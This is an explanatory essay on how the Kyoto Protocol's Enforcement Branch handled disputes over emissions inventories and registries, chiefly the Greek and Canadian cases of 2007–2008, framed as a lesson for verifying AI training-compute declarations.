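# Kyoto Protocol enforcement cases over emissions inventories, and what they suggest for disputed AI compute declarations

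## How a doubt about an emissions inventory became an enforcement case

The Kyoto Protocol is a climate treaty adopted in 1997 and in force since 2005. It committed industrialised countries to limits on their greenhouse gas emissions, first for 2008 to 2012 and then for a second period that ended in 2020. Most of these countries are called "Annex I parties", after the list in the parent treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). A country that emitted less than its limit could sell the difference to a country that emitted more. Buyers therefore needed assurance that the seller's accounts were sound. The Enforcement Branch, the ten-member arm of the Protocol's Compliance Committee, was largely responsible for providing it, and could declare a country in non-compliance and suspend it from trading. The secretariat's list of the Branch's proceedings on the UNFCCC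 website has twelve entries, of which Greece is the first and Ukraine appears twice.

Governments now face a similar accounting problem with artificial intelligence. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train an AI model, and European Union law already imposes some duties based on it. A treaty that capped training compute would depend on compute declarations, in which a developer or a state reports how much a model used or will use. As with emissions, the party that compiles the figure usually has the most to gain from a favourable one.

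### What an error was worth

Each country's target was a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. Its assigned amount, the total it could emit over the five-year first period, was that percentage of its base-year emissions, multiplied by five. Countries counted it in units of one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which puts all greenhouse gases on one scale according to how much they warm the climate.

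Suppose a country had base-year emissions of 100 million tonnes (Mt) and a target of 92 per cent of that level. It could emit an average of 92 Mt a year over the five-year commitment period, so its assigned amount would be 460 Mt, or 460 million units. If its statisticians had counted a refinery twice and the true base-year figure was 97 Mt, the correct assigned amount would have been 446.2 Mt. The country would hold 13.8 million units that corresponded to no emissions reduction, and it could sell them.

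Mistakes in the later inventories (a country's yearly estimates of its emissions and removals, by source) had the same effect. If the country in the example emitted 90 Mt a year, it needed 450 million units and had 10 million to spare. If it reported 88 Mt a year, an understatement of about 2 per cent, it had 20 million to spare and could sell twice as many. Errors could also make the country lose units it was entitled to.

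The same mistake repeated in every year did much less damage. If the country had overstated its emissions by 1 Mt in the base year and in each of the five later years, it would have gained 4.6 million units and used up 5 million. The damaging errors were inconsistencies, where a method or a data source changed somewhere between 1990 and 2012. I think this partly explains why reviewers cared so much about who compiled an inventory and how, as well as about the totals.

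Reviewers also had only one chance to find errors in a country's base-year figures, whereas they could look for errors in its current inventory every year. Under decision 13/CMP.1, adopted by the meeting of the parties that governs the Protocol (the CMP), the secretariat recorded a country's assigned amount once the initial review was over and any dispute about it had ended. After that, the figure "shall remain fixed for the commitment period".

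The inventory also determined how many units a country could sell at any moment. Every country had to keep a commitment period reserve, a stock of units it could not sell, equal to 90 per cent of its assigned amount or five times its most recently reviewed inventory, whichever was lower. For the country in the example, 90 per cent of the assigned amount is 414 Mt, so the reserve was based on the inventory whenever the latest one was below 82.8 Mt. Below that level, each million tonnes missing from the inventory let the country sell another five million units. Countries whose industry had collapsed after 1990 had inventories far below their equivalent thresholds.

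### Six conditions for trading

In decision 11/CMP.1 (annex, paragraph 2) the CMP made the right to transfer or acquire units depend on six conditions. This right is what the Protocol's rules call eligibility. A country had to meet all of the following:

- (a) it was a party to the Protocol;
- (b) its assigned amount was on record, after a calculation that followed decision 13/CMP.1;
- (c) it had a national system, meaning the institutions, staff and procedures for estimating its emissions and removals;
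- (d) it had a national registry, the electronic ledger in which it held and transferred its units;
- (e) it had submitted its most recent annual inventory, in line with the reporting guidelines;
- (f) it submitted the supplementary information on its assigned amount and made the required additions and subtractions, for example for forests.

The first three cases each tested a different condition. Greece's concerned the national system in (c), Canada's the registry in (d) and Croatia's the assigned amount in (b). For the first period, the quality check in condition (e) covered only emissions from sources such as power stations, transport and farming. For sinks, the forests and soils that absorb carbon, a country only had to submit an inventory to meet this condition.

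Each country had to submit an initial report that set out its base-year emissions and showed that it could keep its accounts. Sixteen months later, the country became eligible by default unless the Enforcement Branch had found it ineligible. It could become eligible sooner if the Branch decided not to pursue the questions that reviewers had raised. It then stayed eligible until the Branch suspended it, so delay or deadlock in the Branch favoured the country.

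### From the inventory to the Branch

A case normally began with a routine review. After a country submitted its report or yearly inventory, the secretariat assigned an expert review team, whose members were nominated by governments. The team examined the methods and data, raised its doubts with the country, and then sent a draft report, to which the country could reply with corrections or arguments. If a problem remained unresolved, the team could list it in the final report as a question of implementation, which opened a case before the Compliance Committee. The guidelines for each stage date from the 2005 Montreal session. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* lists them as decisions 19/CMP.1 on national systems, 20/CMP.1 on adjustments and 22/CMP.1 on reviews.

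When the review team judged a country's emissions estimate missing or flawed, it calculated and recommended a replacement, called an adjustment. Adjustments were conservative, meaning they erred against the country, with low figures for the base year and high figures for later years. The country could accept the adjustment or dispute it, and the Enforcement Branch settled any dispute.

Disputes over adjustments had their own procedure, under which the Branch had twelve weeks to decide after learning of the disagreement in writing. According to UNFCCC's *Proposed amendments to the rules of procedure* (2013), the Branch had by then decided only one such dispute, with Slovakia. A country could also lose its eligibility if its adjustments exceeded certain numerical limits.

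Few reviews led to an enforcement case. By October 2008 the Committee had received 36 reviews of initial reports, and UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) names two, those of Greece and Canada, that contained a question of implementation. Most accounts may have been in order, or countries may have fixed the faults while the review was still open. Uneven reviewing may also have kept the number low. In the same report the Committee expressed concern about consistency between review teams and a shortage of experts, and warned that these problems could seriously compromise the reviews on which it based its decisions.

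Either a review team or a country could raise a question. A country could do so about itself, or about another country if it supplied corroborating information. The question went to the Committee's bureau, made up of the chairs and vice-chairs of the Committee's two branches. The bureau sent it either to the Facilitative Branch, which could advise and assist, or to the Enforcement Branch, which could impose consequences. Once the first commitment period had begun, questions about national systems, registries, inventories and eligibility went to the Enforcement Branch. The compliance procedures, in Decision 27/CMP.1, set no deadline for the bureau to allocate a question. It took eight days to allocate the Greek case and two to allocate the Canadian one.

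### Who sat on the Branch, and how they voted

UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), the draft that the parties adopted as decision 27/CMP.1, sets out the composition of the Branch. The CMP elected one member from each of the five regional groups of the United Nations, one from the small island developing states, two from Annex I parties and two from other parties. Each member had an alternate. Members served in their individual capacity, normally for four years, and had to have legal experience.

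Eight of the ten had to be present for a decision. They had to seek consensus first. If that failed, a decision needed three separate majorities among those who cast a vote for or against:

- three quarters of all the members voting;
- more than half of the members from Annex I parties;
- more than half of the members from other parties.

The last two make up what lawyers call the double majority. The regional seats for western and eastern Europe would ordinarily go to people from Annex I countries, which makes four members from the industrialised side and six from the other. If all ten vote, three quarters means eight votes, so two members may dissent. But if both dissenters come from the Annex I side, that side splits two against two and the decision fails for lack of a majority there. Two members from industrialised countries could thus block a finding against an industrialised country.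 When all ten voted, the rule gave the developing-country side no extra blocking power, because denying a majority there would take three dissenters, already enough to defeat the three-quarters vote.

### The expedited procedure

Section IX of decision 27/CMP.1 sets the Enforcement Branch's ordinary timetable. Questions about eligibility followed a faster timetable in section X, because delay could let a country with faulty accounts keep selling units or cause a wrongly suspected country to lose sales. The time limits compare as follows.

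| Step | Ordinary procedure | Expedited procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary examination, from the Branch's receipt of the question | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Country's written submission, from notice of the decision to proceed | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Country's request for a hearing, from the same notice | 10 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Hearing, from the request or the written submission, whichever is later | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
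| Preliminary finding, or decision not to proceed | 4 weeks from the submission or the hearing, or 14 weeks from the notice if there is no submission, whichever is latest | 6 weeks from the notice or 2 weeks from the hearing, whichever is shorter |
| Country's further written submission, from notice of the preliminary finding | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Final decision, from receipt of the further submission | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |

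In the preliminary examination, the Branch asked whether sufficient information supported the question, whether the question was neither trivial nor ill-founded, and whether it rested on a requirement of the Protocol. If any answer was no, the case ended and the secretariat published the decision not to proceed.

If the case went on, the country could argue in writing and in person, and could bring its own experts to the hearing. Hearings were public unless the Branch decided otherwise. The Branch could seek its own expert advice, and competent organisations outside government could send it factual and technical information. The country had a right to see and comment on any information the Branch considered, but its representatives had to leave the room while the members drafted and adopted a decision.

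The expedited procedure could take up to about 14 weeks: two for the preliminary examination, six for the preliminary finding, four for the country's reply and two for the final decision. One government reached the same figure in its comments on the draft rules, published by UNFCCC (2002). By the same count, the ordinary procedure could take up to 35 weeks with a hearing.

Most of the time saved came out of the country's time to prepare, and the words "whichever is shorter" in the fifth row reduced that time further. If a country took its full four weeks for the written submission and had its hearing two weeks later, the preliminary finding was due on the day of the hearing. The Branch heard Greece on 4 and 5 March 2008 and adopted its preliminary finding on 6 March. The members must have worked through much of the case on paper before such a hearing. The country's real chance to change their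 minds was in the four weeks after the preliminary finding, when it knew exactly what it had to answer. If it sent nothing in that time, the Branch had to confirm the finding immediately.

Section IX also let the Branch extend time limits when the circumstances of a case warranted it. Because the provision refers to the limits "in this section", a literal reading excludes the shorter limits in section X.

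The speed mattered at the start of the first period because countries became eligible by default sixteen months after submitting their initial reports, and reviewers had the first twelve of those months to finish their work. That left about 17 weeks for the bureau's allocation of a case, the sending of notices and the 14-week procedure itself. A late review could use up the whole margin, and some were late, including Canada's, which came out almost thirteen months after its initial report.

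### What a finding cost

When the Branch found that a country had broken the rules on national systems, inventories, registries or reporting, it declared the country in non-compliance and required it to submit a plan within three months, or later if the Branch thought that appropriate. The plan had to analyse the causes of the failure, describe the remedies and set a timetable of no more than twelve months for them. The Branch reviewed the plan, and the country then had to report regularly on its progress.

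If the failure meant that the country no longer met one of the eligibility conditions, the Branch also had to suspend its eligibility. The members were to consider the cause, type, degree and frequency of the non-compliance when applying the declaration and the plan, but the paragraph on suspension has no such language. A country with an unfinished registry therefore faced the same suspension as one with a worthless inventory, and the two cases could differ only in how long each country took to fix the problem.

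Suspension reached all three of the Protocol's market mechanisms, whose parallel eligibility rules UNFCCC (2012) set side by side. A suspended country lost the right to do any of the following:

- transfer or acquire units of any type through emissions trading, the sale of units between countries;
- transfer or acquire the emission reduction units that came from joint implementation, which covered projects in other industrialised countries;
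- count certified emission reductions, the credits from Clean Development Mechanism projects in developing countries, towards its own target.

The trading ban also applied to companies that the government had authorised to trade under the Protocol. They could not transfer or acquire units until the suspension ended.

A suspended country still had to meet its emissions target. If it had a surplus, it lost income from selling units, and if it was heading for a shortfall, it could not buy units to cover it. The second problem could be severe if the suspension continued after the final review of the commitment period, because the country could not buy units during the further hundred days allowed for meeting targets. If a country then missed its target, the Branch would take 1.3 tonnes from its next assigned amount for every tonne of excess, require another plan and bar it from selling.

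The legal force of these procedures was in some doubt. Article 18 of the Protocol requires a treaty amendment for any compliance procedure with binding consequences, and Saudi Arabia proposed one. According to the UNFCCC session record, the parties instead adopted the procedures by ordinary decision and put off the question of an amendment, aiming to settle it by their third session, in 2007. The doubt seems more serious for the 1.3 penalty than for suspension, because the CMP had made compliance with the reporting rules a condition of eligibility when it set the terms of the market, so a suspended country lost access that had always been conditional.

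### The way back, and the narrow appeal

A suspension lasted until the Branch reinstated the country, which had to request reinstatement either through an expert review team or from the Branch directly. If the review team reported that the question of implementation no longer existed, the Branch had to restore eligibility unless its members believed that the problem persisted. If the country applied directly, the Branch had to decide "as soon as possible". If the members were not satisfied in either case, the expedited procedure started again and could take up to 14 more weeks.

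Reinstatement depended on whether the question of implementation remained open, and did not formally require a country to complete its plan. In practice the two were bound to overlap, since the plan described the repairs that would close the question. Before suspension, a split vote in the Branch left a country free to trade, but a suspended country that applied directly for reinstatement needed a decision in its favour, so a split would leave it suspended.

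A country could appeal to the CMP only against a decision relating to its emissions target under Article 3, paragraph 1, and only if it believed that the Branch had denied it due process. It could not appeal on the ground that the Branch had erred about facts or emissions science. On a plain reading, it also could not appeal a decision about a national system, a registry or an inventory, although Croatia lodged an appeal over its assigned amount. A country had 45 days to appeal, and the Branch's decision stood while the appeal was pending. Overturning the decision took a three-quarters majority of the parties present and voting, and the matter then went back to the Branch.

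## Greece, 2007–2008: a national system in transition

The first case to reach the Enforcement Branch began with a change of contractor. Greece submitted its initial report on 29 December 2006, two days before the deadline. The European Union's members had agreed to meet their 8 per cent cut jointly, which allowed Greece to emit 25 per cent more than in its base year. Greek officials put base-year emissions at 111.05 Mt, which gave the country an assigned amount of 694,087,947 units.

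The National Observatory of Athens had compiled the inventory behind those figures under a contract with the Ministry for the Environment that ended in 2007. The expert review team arrived in Athens on 23 April 2007 and learned of the handover during the visit. Paul Filliger, a Swiss expert who had examined the national system for the team, wrote in *National System Greece*, his slides for the later hearing, that the initial report described the system "as it was until this week" (Filliger 2008).

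### What the reviewers could not establish

In UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Greece* (2007), the reviewers called the Observatory's inventory generally accurate and transparent and largely complete, and they passed the national registry without reservation. They were worried about the ministry's plan to take over the technical work itself. They asked who would do what and how the Observatory's knowledge would reach its successors. They also asked to meet the people taking over, but that meeting never took place.

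Greek officials sent documents during the visit and again in June. Most described the old system or the ministry's organisational structure, and none covered the competence of the new staff or the transfer of knowledge. Greece told the reviewers that it was in a transitional period and could supply this information once the period was over. The reviewers listed the matter as a question of implementation, covering the institutional and procedural arrangements, the technical competence of the staff, and the capacity to do the work on time.

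So the reviewers had not caught the new system making a mistake. They had no evidence about how it worked at all.

### The adjustments Greece never answered

The same review also left Greece with 25.4 million fewer units. The team found that Greece had overestimated its base-year emissions in several parts of the energy sector, including carbon dioxide from lignite burned in power stations. It asked Greece for revised estimates but received only further explanations.

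The reviewers' treatment of lubricating oil burned in road vehicles, one of the smaller items, illustrates their method. Greece's figures implied a ratio of lubricant to fuel about nine times the average for the United Kingdom, Romania and Germany, the only other countries that estimated this source. The reviewers started from that average, then considered whether Greece's large fleet of two-stroke mopeds, which burn oil mixed into their petrol, justified a higher figure.

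Six adjustments of this kind cut Greece's base-year emissions by 4.07 Mt, or 3.7 per cent, and reduced its assigned amount to 668,669,806 units. The team also found underestimates in the base year, such as methane from landfills, but adjusted only the overestimates. Underestimates already lowered Greece's assigned amount, so a conservative reviewer had no reason to correct them.

When Greece commented on the draft report on 13 November 2007, it did not say whether it accepted the adjustments. Under the review guidelines, silence counted as acceptance.

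By its next inventory, Greece had stopped defending its original estimate, which suggests that officials saw little reason to contest the reviewers' adjustment. The *Annual Inventory Submission Under the Convention and the Kyoto Protocol* (2008), from Greece's Ministry for the Environment, Physical Planning and Public Works, puts 1990 energy emissions at 77.62 Mt. Greece had first reported 81.76 Mt, which the reviewers adjusted to 77.70 Mt. The new figure is only weak confirmation that the reviewers were right, because the compilers reworked the numbers in response to the review.

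Lead reviewer Oinonen (2008) told the Branch in *Introduction to the Initial Review Report of Greece* that the review report ran to 65 pages. The adjustments took up more than twenty pages and the national system fewer than three, but only the national system led to a case.

### The hearing in Bonn

The reviewers finished their report on 28 December 2007, one day before their twelve-month deadline, and the Compliance Committee formally received the question on 31 December. The bureau passed it to the Enforcement Branch on 7 or 8 January (the Committee's documents differ), and the Branch decided on 22 January to proceed. It invited four experts on national systems to advise it, two of whom had been on the team that reviewed Greece. Greece asked for a hearing and sent a written submission on 26 February. The hearing took place on 4 and 5 March, and Greece's delegation included the deputy environment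 minister.

By then the arrangements had changed again. The ministry had kept overall responsibility for the inventory but had contracted part of the technical work to a new outside body, the National Technical University of Athens. The inventory had therefore gone through two handovers in about a year. According to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008), to which the Branch annexed its preliminary finding, the experts from the review team had three concerns about the move from the Observatory to the ministry:

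- it was unclear how the institutions would keep the work going and how they divided responsibility for it;
- Greece had given no information about the transfer of knowledge from the Observatory to the new team;
- the reviewers had been unable to meet the new staff and assess their competence.

The Branch thought that the move to the university raised the same concerns. It also noted that Greece had missed the deadline for its 2005 inventory. The inventory was due on 15 April 2007, eight days before the reviewers reached Athens, and Greece submitted it on 23 November, more than seven months late. This was the closest thing the Branch had to a direct observation of how the Greek system performed during a handover.

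The Branch adopted its preliminary finding by consensus on 6 March. Its members acknowledged that Greece had made progress, particularly in dividing up responsibilities, but still had questions about staff competence, punctuality and whether the system could survive another transition. They concluded that Greece had been in breach when the review ended in December 2007, and that they had too little information to say it had since solved the problem. On the experts' advice, they decided they could assess the current position only after reviewers had returned to Greece and examined an inventory that the new system had produced.

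### Greece's defence

In April, Greece (2008) sent the Branch a further submission asking it to drop the case. Greece mainly argued that, because it had submitted its 2008 inventory before the 15 April deadline, the maintenance of the system, the competence of the staff and the capacity to work on time were "self-proved". It said the Observatory had finished handing over its knowledge, and that the university's inventory team and officials from other ministries had attended a closing seminar. Greece added that the EU's inventory system, in which it took part, gave further assurance that its reports would be complete and punctual.

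Greece also complained of unequal treatment. It listed faults that reviewers had found in other industrialised countries without raising a question of implementation: unclear roles, unfinished legal arrangements, too few staff, missing quality controls, serious inventory problems and a transitional arrangement like its own. In one country, according to Greece, the national system was considerably behind schedule and the reviewers found no documented procedures for planning, preparing or managing the inventory. These countries only had to send updated information with their next submission, and no one had asked to test their new systems first.

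At the hearing, the Greek delegation pressed its complaint that other countries had been reviewed more leniently. It reported that the secretariat gave no assurance of a consistent approach, and that the reviewers present did not seem to know how other teams had judged similar cases. Greece's submission named none of the countries, so the comparison is hard to check, though it fits the Committee's own worries about consistency. But lenient reviews elsewhere could not show that the Greek system worked, and were at most a reason to examine the other countries more closely.

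One of the two advisers from outside the review team had told the Branch that Greece's system as presented "should be able to produce a reliable inventory". The Branch did not mention this opinion in its preliminary finding.

The objection about timing seems the hardest to answer. The Branch would not judge whether Greece now complied until after a second visit, which could not happen soon. But the rules required a final decision as soon as the Branch had considered Greece's reply, so nothing Greece wrote in the four weeks it had to reply could overturn the finding.

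### Why a punctual inventory was not enough

The Branch confirmed its finding on 17 April 2008, and the suspension took effect at once. It answered the main Greek argument briefly, stating that timely delivery of the inventory "by itself does not demonstrate compliance with the guidelines for national systems". It added that the rules for reviewing initial reports provide for a thorough assessment of every aspect of a country's implementation. It did not discuss the comparison with other countries or the problem of timing.

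Their reasoning depends on the distinction between a good inventory and a reliable system for making one. The inventory that reviewers examined in Athens in 2007 was reasonably good, but the people who had made it were about to leave, so its quality was little evidence of how good the next one would be. The punctual inventory of April 2008 showed that a university team could put a report together in a few months. It did not show whether the ministry's staff understood the methods, whether the Observatory's data and working knowledge had been transferred intact, or what would happen when the university's contract ended in turn.

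Emissions trading under the Protocol required confidence in future inventories. Countries reported with a lag of about two years, so Greece's April 2008 submission covered emissions only up to 2006, and the first inventory to include a year of the commitment period was not due until 2010. When the Branch decided whether Greece could trade, the figures that would determine its surplus or shortfall did not yet exist. The members could only assess whether Greece had an organisation able to produce them every year despite changes of staff and contractor.

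A second visit could test this in a way that documents could not, because reviewers could ask the people responsible for an actual inventory to explain where its figures came from. Without an inventory to discuss, the interviews would have shown only the staff's plans. If the reviewers had read the inventory without interviewing anyone, they would have had to guess who had done the work.

The Branch had written that it needed a new visit "to assess present compliance", yet it determined that Greece "is not in compliance". It treated an unresolved doubt as a continuing failure. This is defensible, since the initial report was meant to demonstrate a country's capacity to account for its emissions, and Greece had not done so. But Greece therefore bore the consequences of the uncertainty, including the part caused by the reviewers' schedule.

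The Branch also had a reason not to wait, because under the sixteen-month rule Greece would have become eligible by default on 29 April 2008, twelve days after the decision. If the members had held the case open until reviewers could return, Greece could have traded for months based on a system that no one had examined.

Eight members voted for the decision and one, René Lefeber, who had joined the consensus in March, voted against. Greece's April submission was the main new material since then, so some part of it may have persuaded him, but the Branch did not record his reasons in the decision. Members did not agree until October that a dissenter could have an explanation annexed to the report of the meeting, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Report on the meeting* (2008).

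Greece's complaint about unequal treatment had some effect outside its own case. UNFCCC reported in the Committee's annual report for 2008 that the Branch decided, at the April meeting where it suspended Greece, to raise the issue of consistency between reviews with the full Committee. The secretariat then prepared a paper comparing what reviewers had written about different countries' national systems. In October, however, the Branch's members said they did not regard their earlier decisions as binding in new cases, so a country could not rely on those decisions to secure equal treatment.

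### The rejected plan and the return visit

Greece submitted its plan on 16 July, one day before its three months ran out. The plan was supposed to set out how the national system would keep working through transitions, and to include administrative arrangements for the reviewers' return. The Branch took it up almost twelve weeks later, on 6 and 7 October, when Greek representatives made a statement and answered questions. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee (2008) concluded that the plan did not meet the requirements and asked Greece for a revised one.

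The problem with the original plan seems to have been partly its form. When the Branch accepted the revised plan, it remarked that the plan now addressed the required elements "explicitly". At the October meeting, the members also drafted new rules that would require a plan to cover each required element in a separate section and respond to any specific issue in the Branch's decision. The draft rules gave the Branch a target of four weeks to assess a plan, about a third of the time Greece had waited.

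The outcome depended much more on the new in-country review than on Greece's revised plan. Reviewers completed the review in September, and the secretariat published their findings on 17 October as UNFCCC's *Report of the individual review of the greenhouse gas inventories of Greece* (2008). Ten days later Greece sent the Branch the plan and a request for reinstatement.

This time the reviewers had met the staff. They reported in-depth discussions on all aspects of the national system, a completed transfer of information and data from the Observatory, and arrangements that were fully operational. They raised no question of implementation. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision Under Paragraph 2 of Section X* (2008) also lists the measures meant to protect the system in future transitions:

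- ministry staff would stay involved throughout the university's five-year contract, and the university would help them learn the inventory work;
- the ministry's climate team had alternates to cover staff turnover;
- the ministry had procedures for archiving all the inventory information itself, whereas in 2007 the Observatory had kept the archive.

Together these measures reduced Greece's dependence on any one contractor, the weakness that the reviewers had found in April 2007. The Branch, whose members included Lefeber, was satisfied and restored Greece's eligibility by consensus on 13 November 2008, after a suspension of 210 days.

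Greece spent most of that time waiting for the review visit and its report. The rejection of its first plan delayed it by at most a few weeks, because the review report came out only ten days later. The inventory that the reviewers judged a considerable improvement was the one Greece had submitted in April as proof that its system was working, so Greece may have been right at the time. But the reviewers also noted further improvements during and after their visit, so the second review itself may have contributed.

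### What the suspension cost

Greece mentioned practical harm only once in its April submission, when it warned that Greek industry might be left in an unfair position, and it gave no figure. Greek companies lost access along with the state, but the national accounts suggest that the government lost little.

Greece had never been eligible before April 2008, so the Branch did not interrupt any existing trade by the state. Greece was ineligible for 198 days from 29 April, when it would have become eligible by default. It also had little to sell. Its adjusted assigned amount allowed average emissions of 133.7 Mt a year, and it had emitted 133.1 Mt in 2006, which left about 0.6 Mt a year to spare before any credit for forests. If Greece had needed to buy units, it could have done so after reinstatement, because countries did not have to cover their emissions until the final accounting after 2012.

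The adjustments that Greece did not contest had much greater consequences for it than the dispute over its national system. Its original assigned amount would have let it emit 138.8 Mt a year, about 5.7 Mt more than it emitted in 2006. The adjustments removed that surplus without a hearing or a vote. The dispute over the national system changed no emissions figure, but it took up submissions, expert advice and decisions over four meetings and brought a deputy minister to Bonn.

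## Canada, 2008: a registry finished during the proceedings

The Compliance Committee received the Canadian case, its second, on 14 April 2008, three days before the Enforcement Branch suspended Greece. It concerned the national registry, the ledger for emission units, which Canada did not have when the reviewers came. Nobody disputed an emissions figure in this case.

In UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Canada* (2008), the expert review team was satisfied with almost everything else, finding that the national system met the guidelines and that the inventory was accurate. During a visit to Ottawa from 5 to 10 November 2007, the team had identified overestimates in the base year, including methane from landfills. Canada's revised estimates, sent in December and again in January, lowered its base-year emissions from 598.9 Mt to 594.0 Mt and its assigned amount by 23.1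 million units, to 2,791.8 million. Greece had lost a similar number of units through adjustments, but Canada corrected the figures itself and the reviewers agreed with the result.

### Buying a ledger

A country's registry had to be able to exchange messages with the international transaction log, the central system the UNFCCC secretariat used to check every transaction a country proposed. Countries had to report thirteen items about their registries, from the database structure to test results, and the reviewers found none of them in Canada's initial report. When asked, Canada later supplied one item in full, the administrator's contact details, and parts of five others. When the secretariat published the review report on 11 April 2008, Canada still had no registry that had passed the checks for connection to the log.

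Canada did not contest this. The *Written Submission of Canada* (2008) dates the start of procurement to 5 July 2007, when Environment Canada asked possible suppliers for information. This was sixteen weeks after Canada submitted the initial report that should have described the registry, and soon after the government announced its own climate plan, Turning the Corner. The ministry invited bids on 8 November, while the reviewers were in Ottawa, and awarded the contract on 14 February 2008. Canadian officials blamed domestic procurement procedures for the delay. Those procedures account for the seven months from July to February, but the government chose when to start them.

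The rest went quickly, probably because the contractor, Perrin Quarles Associates, had already built New Zealand's registry and the one for the Clean Development Mechanism. Canada completed the last technical test on 29 May, fifteen weeks after awarding the contract. It sent its documentation to the log's service desk on 4 June and its written submission to the Branch the next day, claiming to have fully addressed the question.

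### What the assessment of 12 June tested

Canada's claim needed confirmation from someone else, and this came on 12 June, two days before the hearing, when the secretariat published an independent assessment of the registry. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2008) describes the three steps behind such an assessment:

- the operator of the log reviewed the registry's technical and operational documents, which the country submitted with a "readiness" questionnaire;
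- connectivity tests showed whether the registry could communicate securely with the log;
- interoperability tests showed whether it could carry out transactions, reconcile its records with the log and handle notices.

The operator then made a recommendation to the secretariat, which wrote the assessment. The first step depended on the country's own description of its procedures. Canada had written, for example, that two staff members, one of them a supervisor, would have to approve each transaction, and that the software would block any transfer that took the country below its commitment period reserve. The interoperability tests were stronger evidence, because the registry had to work with a system that Canada did not control.

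The assessors found the registry's transaction procedures, security, data storage and recovery measures adequate, and deemed it "sufficiently compliant" with the requirements. They noted some minor limitations, which Canada had to correct before live operations began. They did not judge how the registry performed in use or whether it gave the public the required information, since countries had no obligations on either point until live operations began. The registry had no outside users yet, and its disaster recovery plan consisted of restoring backups.

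The Branch accepted a registry that nobody had used, but requiring live operation would have held Canada to a standard that almost no country then met. In mid-June 2008 only four countries (Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and Russia) had registries in live operation with the log. Greece's registry, which reviewers had passed without reservation in 2007, did not go live until October 2008, along with those of most other EU countries.

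The Branch had invited four experts, including the two who had led the review of Canada, and had asked them in advance how far an independent assessment could settle the question. The secretariat would normally have sent the assessment to the review team, but that team had finished its work, so the Canadian delegation brought it directly to the Branch at the start of the meeting on 14 June. The experts advised that Canada's written submission and the assessment together "would have enabled a technical assessment" that the registry could perform its functions and met the technical standards.

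No one suggested another visit to Ottawa. In the Greek case, reviewers had doubted whether staff would cope with the next handover, and they had to meet the staff to judge. Registry software could be put through the same standard tests in any country, and the results were available immediately.

### Two conclusions for two dates

The Branch adopted its decision by consensus on Sunday 15 June. UNFCCC's *Decision Not to Proceed Further* (2008) contains two conclusions:

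- the status of Canada's registry "resulted in non-compliance" on the date when the secretariat published the review report;
- by the day they decided the case, the members had enough factual evidence not to find Canada in breach.

The members therefore closed the case. They made no declaration of non-compliance, asked for no plan and suspended nothing.

The secretariat had notified Canada of the case on 5 May, so under the six-week limit the Branch had to adopt either a preliminary finding or a decision not to proceed by 16 June. If the assessment had come out a week later, it would probably have made a preliminary finding against Canada. Canada could then have sent the assessment in its reply, and the final result would probably have been the same.

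Before the members adopted the decision, the secretariat told them that it would list Canada as eligible from 9 a.m. on the next working day, fifteen months and a day after Canada's initial report. Austria and Belgium, whose reviewers had raised no question of implementation, waited the full sixteen months, according to the table in UNFCCC (2008). Only a country that had faced such a question could become eligible early, so Canada gained almost a month, although it could not use the time without a live registry.

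### "Is" or "was"

On 11 July Canada sent the Branch a "further written submission", the document a country uses to answer a preliminary finding, although the Branch had not made one. Canada welcomed the result but asked the members to delete the first conclusion and reword the second. It proposed that they say only that the registry had "raised a question of implementation" in April and that Canada had since resolved it.

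Canada's objection, which UNFCCC reproduced in the Compliance Committee's annual report, relied on the present tense in the compliance procedures. The provisions on determining non-compliance and on applying consequences both use the phrase "is not in compliance". Canada concluded that the Branch could judge only the registry's current state and had no mandate to judge its state in April. It also argued that the Branch had not needed to look at the past to decide whether further action was necessary.

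Canada's reading makes good sense for consequences. A plan to repair a working registry would be pointless, and suspension would shut out a country that now met the conditions for trading. A country could normally respond to a finding of non-compliance before it became final. The decision not to proceed ended the case at once, so Canada was recorded as having broken the rules without that chance to respond, a point it did not raise. It probably lost little, since it had already admitted that the registry was late.

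But the Branch had applied no consequences for the past. It mentioned the position in April to explain why it was closing the case, and it could hardly have described a problem as solved without saying that there had been one. The rules also required it to consider the "frequency" of a country's non-compliance when applying consequences, which would be hard to do if its decisions had to leave out repaired breaches. On Canada's reading, a country could ignore a deadline for a year, finish the work in the week of the hearing and have no breach on its record.

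The verb in "is not in compliance" is weaker evidence for Canada's reading than Canada supposed. The same phrase also covers emissions targets, which the Branch could judge only by looking at emissions in earlier years. Canada could have replied that a country could still buy the missing units during the extra hundred days after the final review, so its status on targets could also change until that period ended. The wording fits both readings, and the better argument for the Branch is the practical one about deadlines.

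In the Greek case, too, the Branch had considered both the time of the review and the day of its decision. It suspended Greece because it lacked evidence about Greece's position on the day of the decision, and Canada avoided suspension because it had such evidence. In effect, the Branch based consequences on a country's position on that day, but a country in breach at the time of the review had to show that it had since fixed the problem. Canada's proposed deletion would have removed the reason for requiring that proof.

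The members never answered the argument. At the chairperson's request, the secretariat told Canada that the decision had ended the proceedings, in a message it published in UNFCCC's *Information Note* (2008). Canada could still ask the Committee to annex its comments to the annual report, and did. The Committee printed the objection directly after the decision and did not change the decision's wording.

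### The target that the Branch never judged

Canada had told the reviewers that its registry would go live in July 2008, but told the Branch it would be around the end of that year. It went live on 12 February 2010, almost twenty months after Canada became eligible. Kadinov (2010), in *Standard Independent Assessment Report*, found that the registry had handled no transactions up to the end of 2009, and saw no problem with it. By then Canada had also added a disaster recovery site.

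Canada would have needed the registry mainly to buy units. Its target was 94 per cent of base-year emissions, or an average of 558 Mt a year, and it had emitted 753 Mt in 2004, 35 per cent more than that average. The government's climate plan of August 2007 made clear that it had no intention of meeting the target, according to vLex's *Federal Court Leaves Kyoto Compliance To Parliament*, an account of a lawsuit over the matter. The National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy, an official advisory body, concluded from the plan that Canada would exceed its limit by 34 per cent. The government was still willing to pay for the registry, and Environment Canada wrote in its 2009 plan that the world was "turning the page on Kyoto" but that Canada remained committed to its reporting requirements.

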